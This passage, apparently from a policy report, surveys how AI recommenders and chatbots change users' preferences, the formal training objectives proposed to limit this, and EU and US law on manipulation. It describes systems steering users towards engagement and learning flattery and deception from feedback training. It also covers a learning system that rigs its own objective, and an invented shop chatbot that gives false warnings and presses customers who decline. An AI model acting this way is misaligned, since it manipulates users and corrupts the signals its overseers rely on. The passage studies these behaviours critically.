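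That last promise is the most relevant to steering, because it rules out one objective that could reward changing users. As worded, it covers only time spent, so OpenAI could still optimise for other long-run measures, such as return visits or renewed subscriptions. The promise about answers is similarly limited. OpenAI selects advertisements by "expected relevance and outcomes", and if personalisation is on, it can use past chats and the user's reactions to earlier advertisements. The selection system could therefore learn to influence what people want even if the chatbot's answers remained independent.

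A newer format makes the separation less important. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an advertisement talk to an agent sponsored by the business. The influence is less hidden than in an ordinary answer because the user has chosen to talk to a seller. But the agent works for the advertiser, and the experiment with sponsored books described above found that chatbots can be very persuasive in that role.

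Anthropic's decision to keep Claude free of advertising gives people who dislike such influence an alternative, as one would expect if competition restrains the practice. The decision removes the conflict between users' and advertisers' interests, but a company funded by subscriptions still gains when people come to want its chatbot more.

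## Which changes in preference are legitimate, and whether training can respect the difference

A subscription company gains when people come to want its product more, as does a piano teacher whose pupil comes to love the piano. As Hayek noted, people learn most of their wants from others. They also change their wants on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better, as Tan and colleagues mention. A rule against any system changing what people want would forbid piano lessons as well as the cook's quarrels, so anyone who objects to the quarrels needs a standard that tells the two apart.

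### Four standards and a case against each

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one.

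One reason to side with the earlier Alice is that no system can alter past preferences. But people can start out with preferences they would be better off without. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot first learns his preferences. A chatbot trained to satisfy those preferences would keep encouraging the patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them himself.

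Later preferences often rest on more experience. An adult is usually a better judge of her childhood piano lessons than the child who complained about them. But influencing someone can also make them approve of the influence. If a company trains Alice's assistant to maximise her eventual satisfaction, the assistant may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well, leaving her content but unhealthy.

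Alice's first request was a meta-preference, a wish about her own later wishes. Meta-preferences seem to help identify which changes in preference are legitimate, but they can mislead, because people can be wrong about which of their tastes to be ashamed of. Suppose a man's family taught him that novels are a waste of time, and he wishes he didn't enjoy them. A system that followed this wish would wean him off a harmless pleasure.

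One could instead compare a person's preferences with those they would have developed without the system. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) admit that this baseline is a poor guide when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction. An assistant that talked a gambler out of his habit would move him away from the baseline. The phrase "without the system" is also unclear. If the cook had never opened this app, she might have opened a rival's and found the same quarrels there.

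These failures matter more to a company training a system than to a person judging one case. The cook's new taste fails when judged by her earlier preferences, and probably by her meta-preferences and the baseline too. It passes only because she now likes it, and many people would decide against the feed on those results. Training, however, needs a formula that works in every case, because a system that optimises a formula tends to find the cases where the formula goes wrong.

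### Decision processes with changing rewards

Carroll and colleagues looked for such a formula. Engineers usually model step-by-step choices as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, probabilities for what follows each action, and a reward function that scores each step. The system searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues add the person's state of mind, θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the world. The model therefore includes the probability

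P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s is the state of the world, a is the action, and s′ and θ′ are the states one step later. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Different versions of the same person can now give the same step different scores, so the designer has to decide whose scores to add up.

In their main example, a recommender can show a man called Bob conspiracy material or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores this material at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores any more of it at +100. If the recommender then leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. To complete the example, suppose that Bob scores being left alone at 0 in either state and that the recommender acts three times.

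If Bob's preferences at each step determine that step's score, showing him the material throughout scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Doing nothing scores 0, so the system converts him. With only two steps, the two options would tie. If his final preferences determine the score of every step, converting him scores 300, and it would beat doing nothing even with only one step. If his initial preferences determine every score, converting him scores −300, so the system leaves him alone.

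Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that serving people's initial preferences can also harm them. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now miserable.

The full comparison covers eight objectives.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What happens to Bob | A case where it goes wrong |
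| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each step, scored by the person's preferences at that moment | It converts him | Bob |
| Final reward | Every step, scored by the person's preferences at the end | It converts him | Bob, even with a single step |
| Initial reward | Every step, scored by the person's starting preferences | It leaves him alone | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
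| Natural shifts reward | Each step, scored by the preferences the person would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system | It leaves him alone | A tutor could not give a pupil new interests |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | It leaves him alone | Clickbait, which pays at once and disappoints later |
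| Privileged reward | Every step, scored by the preferences the designer considers correct | It depends on the designer | Derek, if the designer favours his ambition |
| ParetoUD | The best policies among those that no version of the person rates below doing nothing | It leaves him alone | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. Their examples are tiny, but a single failure shows that an objective isn't safe in general. The examples can't show how often each objective would fail in a real product.

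A ninth objective might do no better. If we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy material with piano lessons, which a pupil hates at first and then loves, most people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a different story, and infer that the right objective sometimes can't be determined from the mathematics. Whether a change is legitimate depends on what the change is and how it comes about, and the rewards and probabilities don't represent either.

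Common training methods resemble some of the worse objectives in the table. A recommender trained on long-run clicks adds up reactions based on users' preferences at the time, so it approximates real-time reward. When people compare a chatbot's answers after reading them, the answers may already have influenced the preferences they judge by, as under final reward. Carroll and colleagues think this helps explain why such training can produce flattery and deception.

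Shortening the period over which a system seeks reward reduces some kinds of influence and worsens others. A system that optimises only two steps ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it also doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust when it recommends clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but longer horizons also give a system more time to gain reward from slow changes in taste.

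### Penalising preference shifts

Another approach keeps the usual objective but penalises the system for changes in preference that nobody has vetted. Carroll and colleagues proposed this for recommenders in 2022. A company would first use its records of what users saw and chose to train a model of how their tastes change. Before launching a new recommender, it could use the model to predict how the recommender would affect those tastes. The company would also choose some "safe shifts", changes in taste that it trusts not to be especially harmful, and penalise the recommender for straying from them.

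The researchers treated two shifts in preference as safe, no change and the change that would happen if the recommender picked items at random, a rough substitute for having no recommender. They scored every item by the user's current taste, her initial taste and the taste she would have had under random recommendations, then trained the system on the sum of the three scores. They tested it on simulated users.

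| Score | Trained on engagement alone | Trained with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By current tastes (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The sum was expected to rise, since the second system was trained on it. The more useful result is that engagement fell by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulated users so that steering them would increase engagement, and the loss could be much smaller where steering doesn't have that effect.

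A real company could not observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers repeated the test with a model trained only on choices. The penalty still worked. The learned model overestimated the total for the system that steered users, giving 7.17 instead of the true 3.36, but it still ranked the two systems correctly. A company could therefore use such a model to choose between feeds, but might badly underestimate how much its existing feed changes people.

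Ashton and Franklin think that penalising the wrong kind of preference shift is promising, but they object to defining a natural shift as the one random recommendations would produce. Random recommendations reflect whatever the catalogue contains, so they aren't neutral. If nine tenths of the cookery videos on an app are quarrels, a random feed would show the cook mostly quarrels, and the company could count her drift towards them as safe.

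### Keeping preferences where they are

Dean and Morgenstern set the stricter goal of showing people things they like without changing their tastes. They reward the recommender for the dot product of the user's current and initial tastes, which is highest when the two are identical.

Always showing her the item closest to her taste doesn't achieve this, because in Dean and Morgenstern's model her taste then moves the rest of the way to that item. If a company showed everyone the item closest to their taste, people who began with slightly different tastes would end up with the same one. Their paper calls this "mode collapse".

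Their solution is to choose at random among items on different sides of her taste, so that the pulls cancel. Suppose a comedy and a drama point in directions 60 degrees apart and her taste points midway between them. If the system shows both equally often, they pull equally hard in opposite directions. If her taste happens to drift 10 degrees towards the comedy, the drama pulls about one and a half times as hard as the comedy and brings it back.

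This requires a catalogue with suitable items around each person's taste. People must also become less impressionable over time, since otherwise every item keeps changing their tastes, which never settle. The system also needs information about what each person liked at the start, which it usually has to gather by showing them items that change what they like.

Even if all this worked, it would suit only some people. The cook might be grateful for it, but if someone had just signed up to learn about opera, the system would work to keep her as ignorant as when she started.

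### Learning that a system cannot rig

A system that is still learning its objective while pursuing it can also cheat by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. If the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor", he can set his own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

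They call a learning process unriggable if nothing the system does can change, on average, the objective it ends up with. In symbols, write R̄(h) for the average reward function that the system would adopt after a complete history h of actions and observations. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the total

the sum, over all histories h, of P(h | π) · R̄(h)

is the same for every policy π.

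A system with a riggable process can behave strangely. Suppose that asking the mother takes 1 point off the score for either career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, although he could have avoided the penalty whichever career he wanted. In a simulation where both parents would say "doctor", the system learned never to ask. It stayed officially undecided and pursued the banker's money, with an expected score of 4.9 but a true score of −0.1. A company's feed could similarly avoid asking the cook whether she still wanted to learn to cook, if asking would commit it to a less profitable answer.

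Unriggability alone does not rule out manipulation. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program will play white or black, and its goal is normally to win. Before the toss, it can reverse that goal so that it is rewarded for losing. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so its average objective stays the same, but losing at chess is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, "uninfluenceable", under which the objective depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not alter.

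They show how to make any learning process meet this condition. A designer tells the system to pursue the goal that a person would have written down in an hour if the system had never been switched on, rather than the goal the person actually writes down. The system can still interfere with what the person writes, but gains nothing by it. For the cook, this would mean serving the tastes she would have had without the feed, so the method has the same weaknesses as the baseline standard.

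Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This is also a practical drawback, because users need to be able to correct a feed that has misunderstood them.

The condition also fails to protect the user from some other harms. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a plain-language introduction to the paper, imagines a system with the fixed objective of making a person smile. The system cannot rig its objective, because it has nothing left to learn, but it has a strong incentive to drug the person. A video company that fixed its objective as watch time would also satisfy the condition.

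### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin argue that no analysis of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system has to find out what people think of their own preferences. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushroom recipes would help him. People also care how a change comes about, and may welcome one that results from their own efforts but resent the same change if a company caused it.

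They suggest that a system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone should ask first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show people what it thinks they like. A user who had watched a few musicals from the 1970s could then say whether this was a real interest or a passing one.

Asking the cook to consent to each recommendation would not have helped her, because each video changed her very little and she would have agreed to it. It would have been more useful to tell her at the start that people with similar habits usually cook less after three months on the feed, and then ask whether she wanted that. The prediction would have to be accurate, and a company has little reason to make it sound alarming.

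Meta-preferences are usually more stable than ordinary preferences, but Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could target them first, so that its later changes to ordinary preferences would count as legitimate. Nobody knows how easy this would be. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that any attempt to correct preferences, including by appeal to meta-preferences, relies on standards from outside those preferences, since someone has to decide what counts as full information or as a distorting condition such as addiction. To discount the guilt that the man feels about novels, for example, one needs a view about novels or about how his family brought him up.

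### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that systems will change people and propose a limit on how much. Let π be the policy that a company wants to use and π₀ a baseline policy for comparison. The gap at time t is the distance between the preferences that the company expects the person to have under each:

Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀])

A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

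where B is a budget for the whole period and δ_max is a cap on the gap at any one time.

In the earlier one-user example, the steering feed moved the user's taste from 0.2 to 0.82 over 100 rounds. If the baseline is the feed that matched her taste exactly, a cap of 0.1 would stop the steering feed after 16 rounds, when she was at 0.3. A budget of 5 over the 100 rounds is tighter, because every round she spends away from 0.2 uses up some of it. If the feed pushed at its usual rate and then held her steady, it would have to stop pushing after eight rounds, when she was at about 0.25.

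This cap is the clearest of the proposed limits, and it could catch slow drift that doesn't show up in ratings. As written, it restricts how far a person may be from the baseline, so a system could still move someone the full distance in one step. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but that would require capping how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

The rule also measures distance without regard to direction, so learning to love the cello and learning to love quarrels could count equally against the budget. Kanwal and Tran partly address this by letting the baseline vary, so that a company might compare a teaching program with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They add other constraints. One forbids making people's factual beliefs less accurate where their preferences depend on them. Another requires that people not regret the path they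 took, but it judges regret by their final preferences, so a feed that had changed someone completely could pass. They leave others to choose the distance measure, baseline, budget and cap, and acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements.

### Replacing preferences as the target

If every formula needs a value judgement from outside, designers could start with that judgement. Tan and colleagues propose that a system should aim to meet the standards of its role, such as tutor or assistant, and treat preferences as information that helps it do so. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, admits that some choices have no clear best answer, lets a person's values grow without manipulating them, and won't help one person harm another.

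They argue that chatbot training already works a little like this. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it themselves. Developers could ask them to judge more directly whether the chatbot behaved as a good assistant should.

Roles create their own incentive problem, because a system that scores higher on some kinds of request than on others can gain by persuading users to make the higher-scoring kind. Tan and colleagues suggest designing systems that try to do well within each context but have no preference between contexts. They say it is still unclear how to do this at scale.

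A standard such as "do not manipulate" requires the same distinction that the formulas failed to capture. Its advantage is that people can argue about what a tutor owes a pupil, and have long done so, whereas hardly anyone can argue about the right value of B. The approach works best where a role already has recognised duties. A cookery teacher who led her class from recipes into gossip would be failing at her job. It is harder to say what a video feed is supposed to do, and a company that called it entertainment could claim that the cook got what it was meant to provide.

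Edelman and colleagues want richer descriptions of what people value, which they call "thick models of value". A preference ranking records that someone puts family above career but not why, and it looks the same whether she reached it by reflection or under pressure. A thick model would include her reasons and how her values support one another. If she told an assistant that she cared about her health, for instance, the assistant might use such a model to infer that she meant energy and joy, not simply a longer life. The model might also distinguish a change in her values that she would endorse after more thought from one caused by manipulation. That distinction is central to the debate, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

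### Whether companies would adopt these limits

Companies restrain their systems without outside pressure when doing so is profitable. YouTube had a commercial reason to move away from clickbait, because users who lose trust in a service watch less. Some companies also sell changes that customers have asked for. The maker of a language-learning app has good reason to ask users what they want to be able to do, since those who make progress are more likely to renew.

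The limits cost a company most when some tastes earn it more than others, which is also when they are most needed. If all tastes earn the same amount, a budget for influence costs it almost nothing. In the one-user example, where they don't, a company that kept to the budget of 5 would end up earning about 0.25 a round instead of 0.81. A competitor that ignored the budget could spend the difference on attracting the company's customers.

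A company might still adopt the cheaper measures. It already has the records needed to estimate how a new feed changes people, and showing users what the system has inferred about them could please them and improve its predictions. But the company would choose its own baseline, measure of distance and list of safe shifts. Under pressure, it could make lenient choices, and nobody outside would have the data to challenge them.

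Even designers who wanted to choose well would have to persuade people who see only summaries. Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. An engineer who proposed the recommender penalty from the 2022 simulation would have to explain a possible 30% fall in engagement. None of these figures would show the penalty's benefit, which is that the cook still wants to cook.

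## Whether the law should restrain preference-learning systems

A video company that stops steering its users may lose them to a rival that keeps doing so. A law could remove this disadvantage by binding both companies, but lawmakers would have to choose what to regulate. They could ban certain techniques, restrict the objectives or data used in training, change how companies earn money, or hold them liable for harm.

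### Banning manipulative techniques

A ban on manipulative techniques targets what critics object to while still allowing honest persuasion. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act contains a broad ban of this kind. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

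A regulator has to establish that someone supplied or used an AI system, that the system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, that the technique had the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. The non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how to interpret each condition.

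The Commission interprets the word "purposefully" broadly enough to include systems whose makers did not plan to manipulate anyone. A technique qualifies if it "objectively" aims to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, which is close to Klenk's idea that a system can have an aim without having a mind. The Commission accepts that a system may learn such techniques without anyone intending it, for example because manipulation earns good ratings during training on human feedback. It exempts incidental behaviour, provided the company took suitable precautions against any likely serious harm.

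A technique materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It need only be likely to have this effect. Regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can consider a particular person's reaction if the manipulation is personalised. In the Commission's view, making an informed decision involves understanding how the system may affect one's behaviour, and few users of a feed understand this.

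Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Regulators should weigh how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that harm may accumulate over time and that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. In one of the European Commission's examples, the ban does not apply to a therapy chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking, because the chatbot does no significant harm. Philosophers who think manipulation wrongs people even when it benefits them would want a broader ban.

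The man whose chatbot praised his restaurant plan might have a case if he lost his savings. The company could call the flattery incidental, but it would have to show that it had taken precautions against a fault developers have known about for years. The cook has a weaker case because a regulator might not consider the loss of a hobby and many evenings significant harm, especially since the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly.

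*The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, written while the Act was still a draft, criticised this approach to harm. The draft banned only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerable people. The article called for a ban on a wider range of techniques, which the final Act includes. It also argued that harm to people's time and autonomy should count, but the Act lists neither separately. Its more basic criticism was that changes in behaviour also change preferences, so many small influences can add up to a large change in someone's life.

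The Act's test is hard to apply to such changes because it depends on what the person would otherwise have decided. None of the cook's choices looks distorted compared with what she wanted last week, but many do compared with what she wanted when she installed the app. The Commission leaves room for the longer comparison by mentioning effects on how people form opinions, and addiction-like behaviour that takes time to cause harm. A regulator would still need evidence that the feed had changed her, and the companies hold most of it. Carroll and colleagues observe that platforms rarely let outsiders study their systems' effects because the findings could damage the platforms' reputations. About a year after the bans took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

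Opponents of a general ban on manipulation often argue that the term is too vague for a law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supports a right not to be manipulated. His book *Manipulation* (2025) discusses online tricks that take people's time and money, and in earlier work he compared some of them to theft. But he has argued that a general ban could cover too much and leave people unsure what it forbids, so lawmakers should start with specific practices.

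The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), published on 11 November, would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also ban a list of specific designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add to that list. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal counts ten such designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. When the proposal appeared, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position on it.

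The proposal could help the cook more than the AI Act does, because consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. A regulator could then treat her decision to keep watching much like a purchase. But the blacklist covers recognisable tricks, not the order of the videos, which is what changed the cook. Her case would therefore depend on the general ban, and so on the vague word that the list was meant to avoid.

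### Restricting the objective

Lawmakers could instead ban companies from training feeds on long-run watch time. This would address the cause of steering, and nobody would have to judge whether a particular video or sentence was manipulative. An auditor could check compliance by inspecting the training code and the company's records of how it chose between versions.

The main difficulty with banning one long-run measure is that a company could switch to another, such as return visits, that rewards the same changes in users. A ban on every long-run measure would prevent this, but it would also stop a language-learning app from training on whether its pupils can hold a conversation after a year. Regulators would need to know which objectives are harmless, and researchers have not yet found a formula that works in every case.

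The article on the draft AI Act proposes involving users in this choice. It points out that companies develop many systems by experimenting on people to change their behaviour, and measure success by clicks or time on a site. It would apply the principles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and of the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical research drawn up after the Second World War. Companies would need users' informed consent and the kind of ethical oversight that review boards give medical research.

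Comparing companies with universities makes this proposal attractive. A university psychologist who wanted to find out which videos keep people watching past midnight would normally need a review board's approval. A company can run the same test on far more people without asking anyone, even though it has a financial interest in the result.

However, companies run huge numbers of tests, and most are harmless, such as moving a button. Under the article's proposal, companies would need consent only for experiments that materially alter behaviour, but they often run a test because they do not know whether it will change behaviour. People might also tick a consent box without reading the terms, and one user's consent would not protect anyone else the system affects.

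A review board might approve a system's training objective instead of each test. A video company, for example, would explain what it planned to reward, over what period, and how it would check whether users' preferences had changed. The board could then question a plan to train on three months of watch time without having to review tests of button colours. It would also need to approve safety tests quickly, because the best way to find out whether a feed changes people is to run an experiment.

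### Limiting the data

The best reason to restrict the personal data a feed can use is that it cannot tailor its influence to someone it has no data about. Compliance is also fairly easy to check, since an investigator can see which records enter a system without having to decide what counts as manipulation.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest online platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would add limits on advertising. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that traders could not use profiling to target someone they knew with reasonable certainty to be a minor, or base targeted advertisements on especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment also included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities,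 but the proposed act's article on targeting does not contain one.

California went further for children with a 2024 law on addictive feeds, which bars platforms from showing minors feeds based on their personal data unless a parent consents. New York passed a similar law the same year. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a rule that hid like counts from minors by default.

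Restrictions on personal data also remove useful recommendations, and they do not stop a company from steering everyone in the same direction. If the most popular cookery videos show people quarrelling, a feed that ranks by popularity will show them to the cook without using any data about her. She would at least see the same videos as other people, so she and her friends could notice the shift towards quarrels and talk about it.

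### Changing the business model

Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs are a predictable result of business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, companies will respond to a ban on one design by looking for another, and gradient training makes that search easy. The digital rights network EDRi similarly argues in *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) that existing laws don't address the structural causes. It wants the law to require fairness by design and by default.

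Opponents of legal restraints argue that advertising pays for services many people could not otherwise afford, so forcing companies to charge would hurt poorer users most. They add that subscriptions also give companies an incentive to steer users.

A milder measure is to make companies keep attention-holding features off by default until a user turns them on. The Commission considered requiring this for all users but, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi, rejected it partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Article 17 of its proposal instead relies largely on letting users switch off features such as autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive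 design" in their operative provisions.

Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners, which companies made so hard to get through that people came to resent privacy law. She cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. This is weak evidence about public opinion, since these respondents already favoured regulation, but it shows that many supporters wanted more than the Commission proposed.

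The switch would help the cook only a little. With autoplay off, she would have to choose each video, which might give her time to remember the recipes. But the app would still offer her videos of quarrels, because the proposal would not change the objective it optimises.

### Holding companies responsible for harm

Lawmakers can make companies liable for harm their systems cause without prescribing the methods they use. This suits a technology that changes quickly, and it gives the company, which knows the most about its system, a reason to look for harm. But liability may apply only after people have been hurt. Slow changes in taste are also hard to trace to one product, and users who like what they are now shown have little reason to sue.

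The Digital Services Act is meant to intervene earlier, by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to people's wellbeing. In August 2024, TikTok made a binding commitment under the Act to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. This comes closer to addressing the cook's complaint than the off switch does, because the Commission treated the recommender itself as part of the problem.

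The clearest US action on companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, also concerns harm. A California law in force since January 2026 requires their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors to take breaks, and it lets injured people sue. Legislators removed an earlier draft's restrictions on unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use the chatbots more. The law therefore covers some of the worst outcomes of attachment but not the training that may encourage it.

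### Speech, paternalism and cost

The free-speech objection is strongest in the United States, where courts often treat choosing and arranging other people's words as a form of expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court took this view of platforms that apply their own standards to posts. But it left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that defends its feed as a neutral reflection of what people want therefore has a weaker claim that the feed expresses the company's opinions. Courts also have not settled whether chatbot output is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output that way at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide.

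A law that restricts a system's objective or training data burdens speech less than one that restricts content. If California told the video company not to show quarrels between chefs, it would be choosing what people may watch. Under a rule against training on three months of watch time, the company could still show the quarrels and the cook could still search for them. Courts might still scrutinise that rule because it would affect how many people see the quarrels, but it would not depend on anyone's opinion of the videos.

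Some people object that such laws are paternalistic, since adults can decide how to spend an evening. This is a good argument against forbidding the quarrels, but a weaker one against limiting how a company influences the decision. Many people already want help with their habits, as the experiment with phone limits suggests. The objection is stronger against a complete ban on long-run objectives, because some adults would choose a feed that tried to broaden their tastes. A law could let them opt in after an honest explanation.

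Regulation can also protect large companies from competition. A compliance programme that costs a million euros is trivial for Meta but could ruin a start-up. The Digital Services Act deals with this by reserving its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, but that leaves small apps free to steer their users. Short, specific bans, such as a ban on fake notifications, are better in this respect because a start-up can comply without a legal department.

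Losing useful personalisation would be a real drawback of restraining these systems. In its October 2025 feedback to the Commission, summarised in *TikTok and the Digital Fairness Act*, TikTok argued that personalisation benefits consumers and small businesses, opposed blanket bans on features, and asked the EU to enforce its existing laws first. PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that existing laws partly cover many of these practices. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that consumer law often forbids deceptive design, but says the designs spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments.

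The size of the loss depends on what the law restricts. A limit on collecting data about what the cook watches would stop an app from learning that she prefers Thai food. A limit on the app's objective would still let it use that knowledge to find her a good curry, and would remove only the reward for making her prefer quarrels. The AI Act is compatible with this kind of help. The Commission counts personalised recommendations as persuasion when the system is transparent and follows users' preferences and controls.

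### A shopping assistant trained on ratings and sales

An invented case shows how the main rules differ. An online shop trains a chatbot to give answers that score highly. Each answer's score is its average customer rating out of five, plus a tenth of its expected profit in euros. A customer says that her food mixer has become noisy. One possible answer explains how to repair it, which customers rate 4.6 and which earns nothing, so it scores 4.6. Another recommends a new mixer for €300. Customers rate it 4.4, and it has a 10% chance of earning the shop €60, so its expected profit is €6 and it scores 4.4 + 0.6 = 5.0. Training therefore favours the sale, though it would favour the repair if the score were based on ratings alone.

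Recommending a new mixer is ordinary selling, and no rule here forbids it. But suppose the chatbot learns to claim falsely that noisy mixers are dangerous and to ask again whenever a customer declines.

| Rule or proposal | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| AI Act | The false warning is a deceptive technique, but an unnecessary €300 purchase is probably not significant harm |
| Existing EU consumer law | The warning is probably unlawful, because it is likely to make an average customer buy something she otherwise would not |
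| Digital Fairness Act, if adopted | The warning would remain unlawful, and the blacklist might cover the repeated requests |
| Consent to experimentation | The shop would need customers' informed consent before training on their reactions, if this materially changed what they did |
| Sunstein's approach | Lawmakers could ban false warnings and repeated requests as specific practices |
| California's companion chatbot law | It would not apply, because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service |

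The AI Act matters more if the customer is already deep in debt and the chatbot persuades her to borrow for a new kitchen. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or social or economic situation, which the Commission says can include over-indebtedness. A regulator would not have to show that the chatbot had impaired her ability to make an informed decision, but would still have to show material distortion of her behaviour and significant harm.

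Most of these rules would be hard to apply to a subtler version of the chatbot. Suppose the shop rewards the chatbot for sales over a whole year, and it learns to mention occasionally how other people have modernised their kitchens. Everything it says is true. The customer can afford what she buys, rates the advice highly and, by the end of the year, wants a kitchen she would once have found extravagant. Only the rule requiring consent to experimentation clearly applies to the training that produced this result, and she might have consented.

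A regulator could still learn whether the chatbot had created the wish if the shop ran a randomised trial comparing the chatbot with a version trained on ratings alone. If a law required large retailers to run such trials and hand over the results, the regulator could judge the sales objective without deciding whether any single remark was manipulative.
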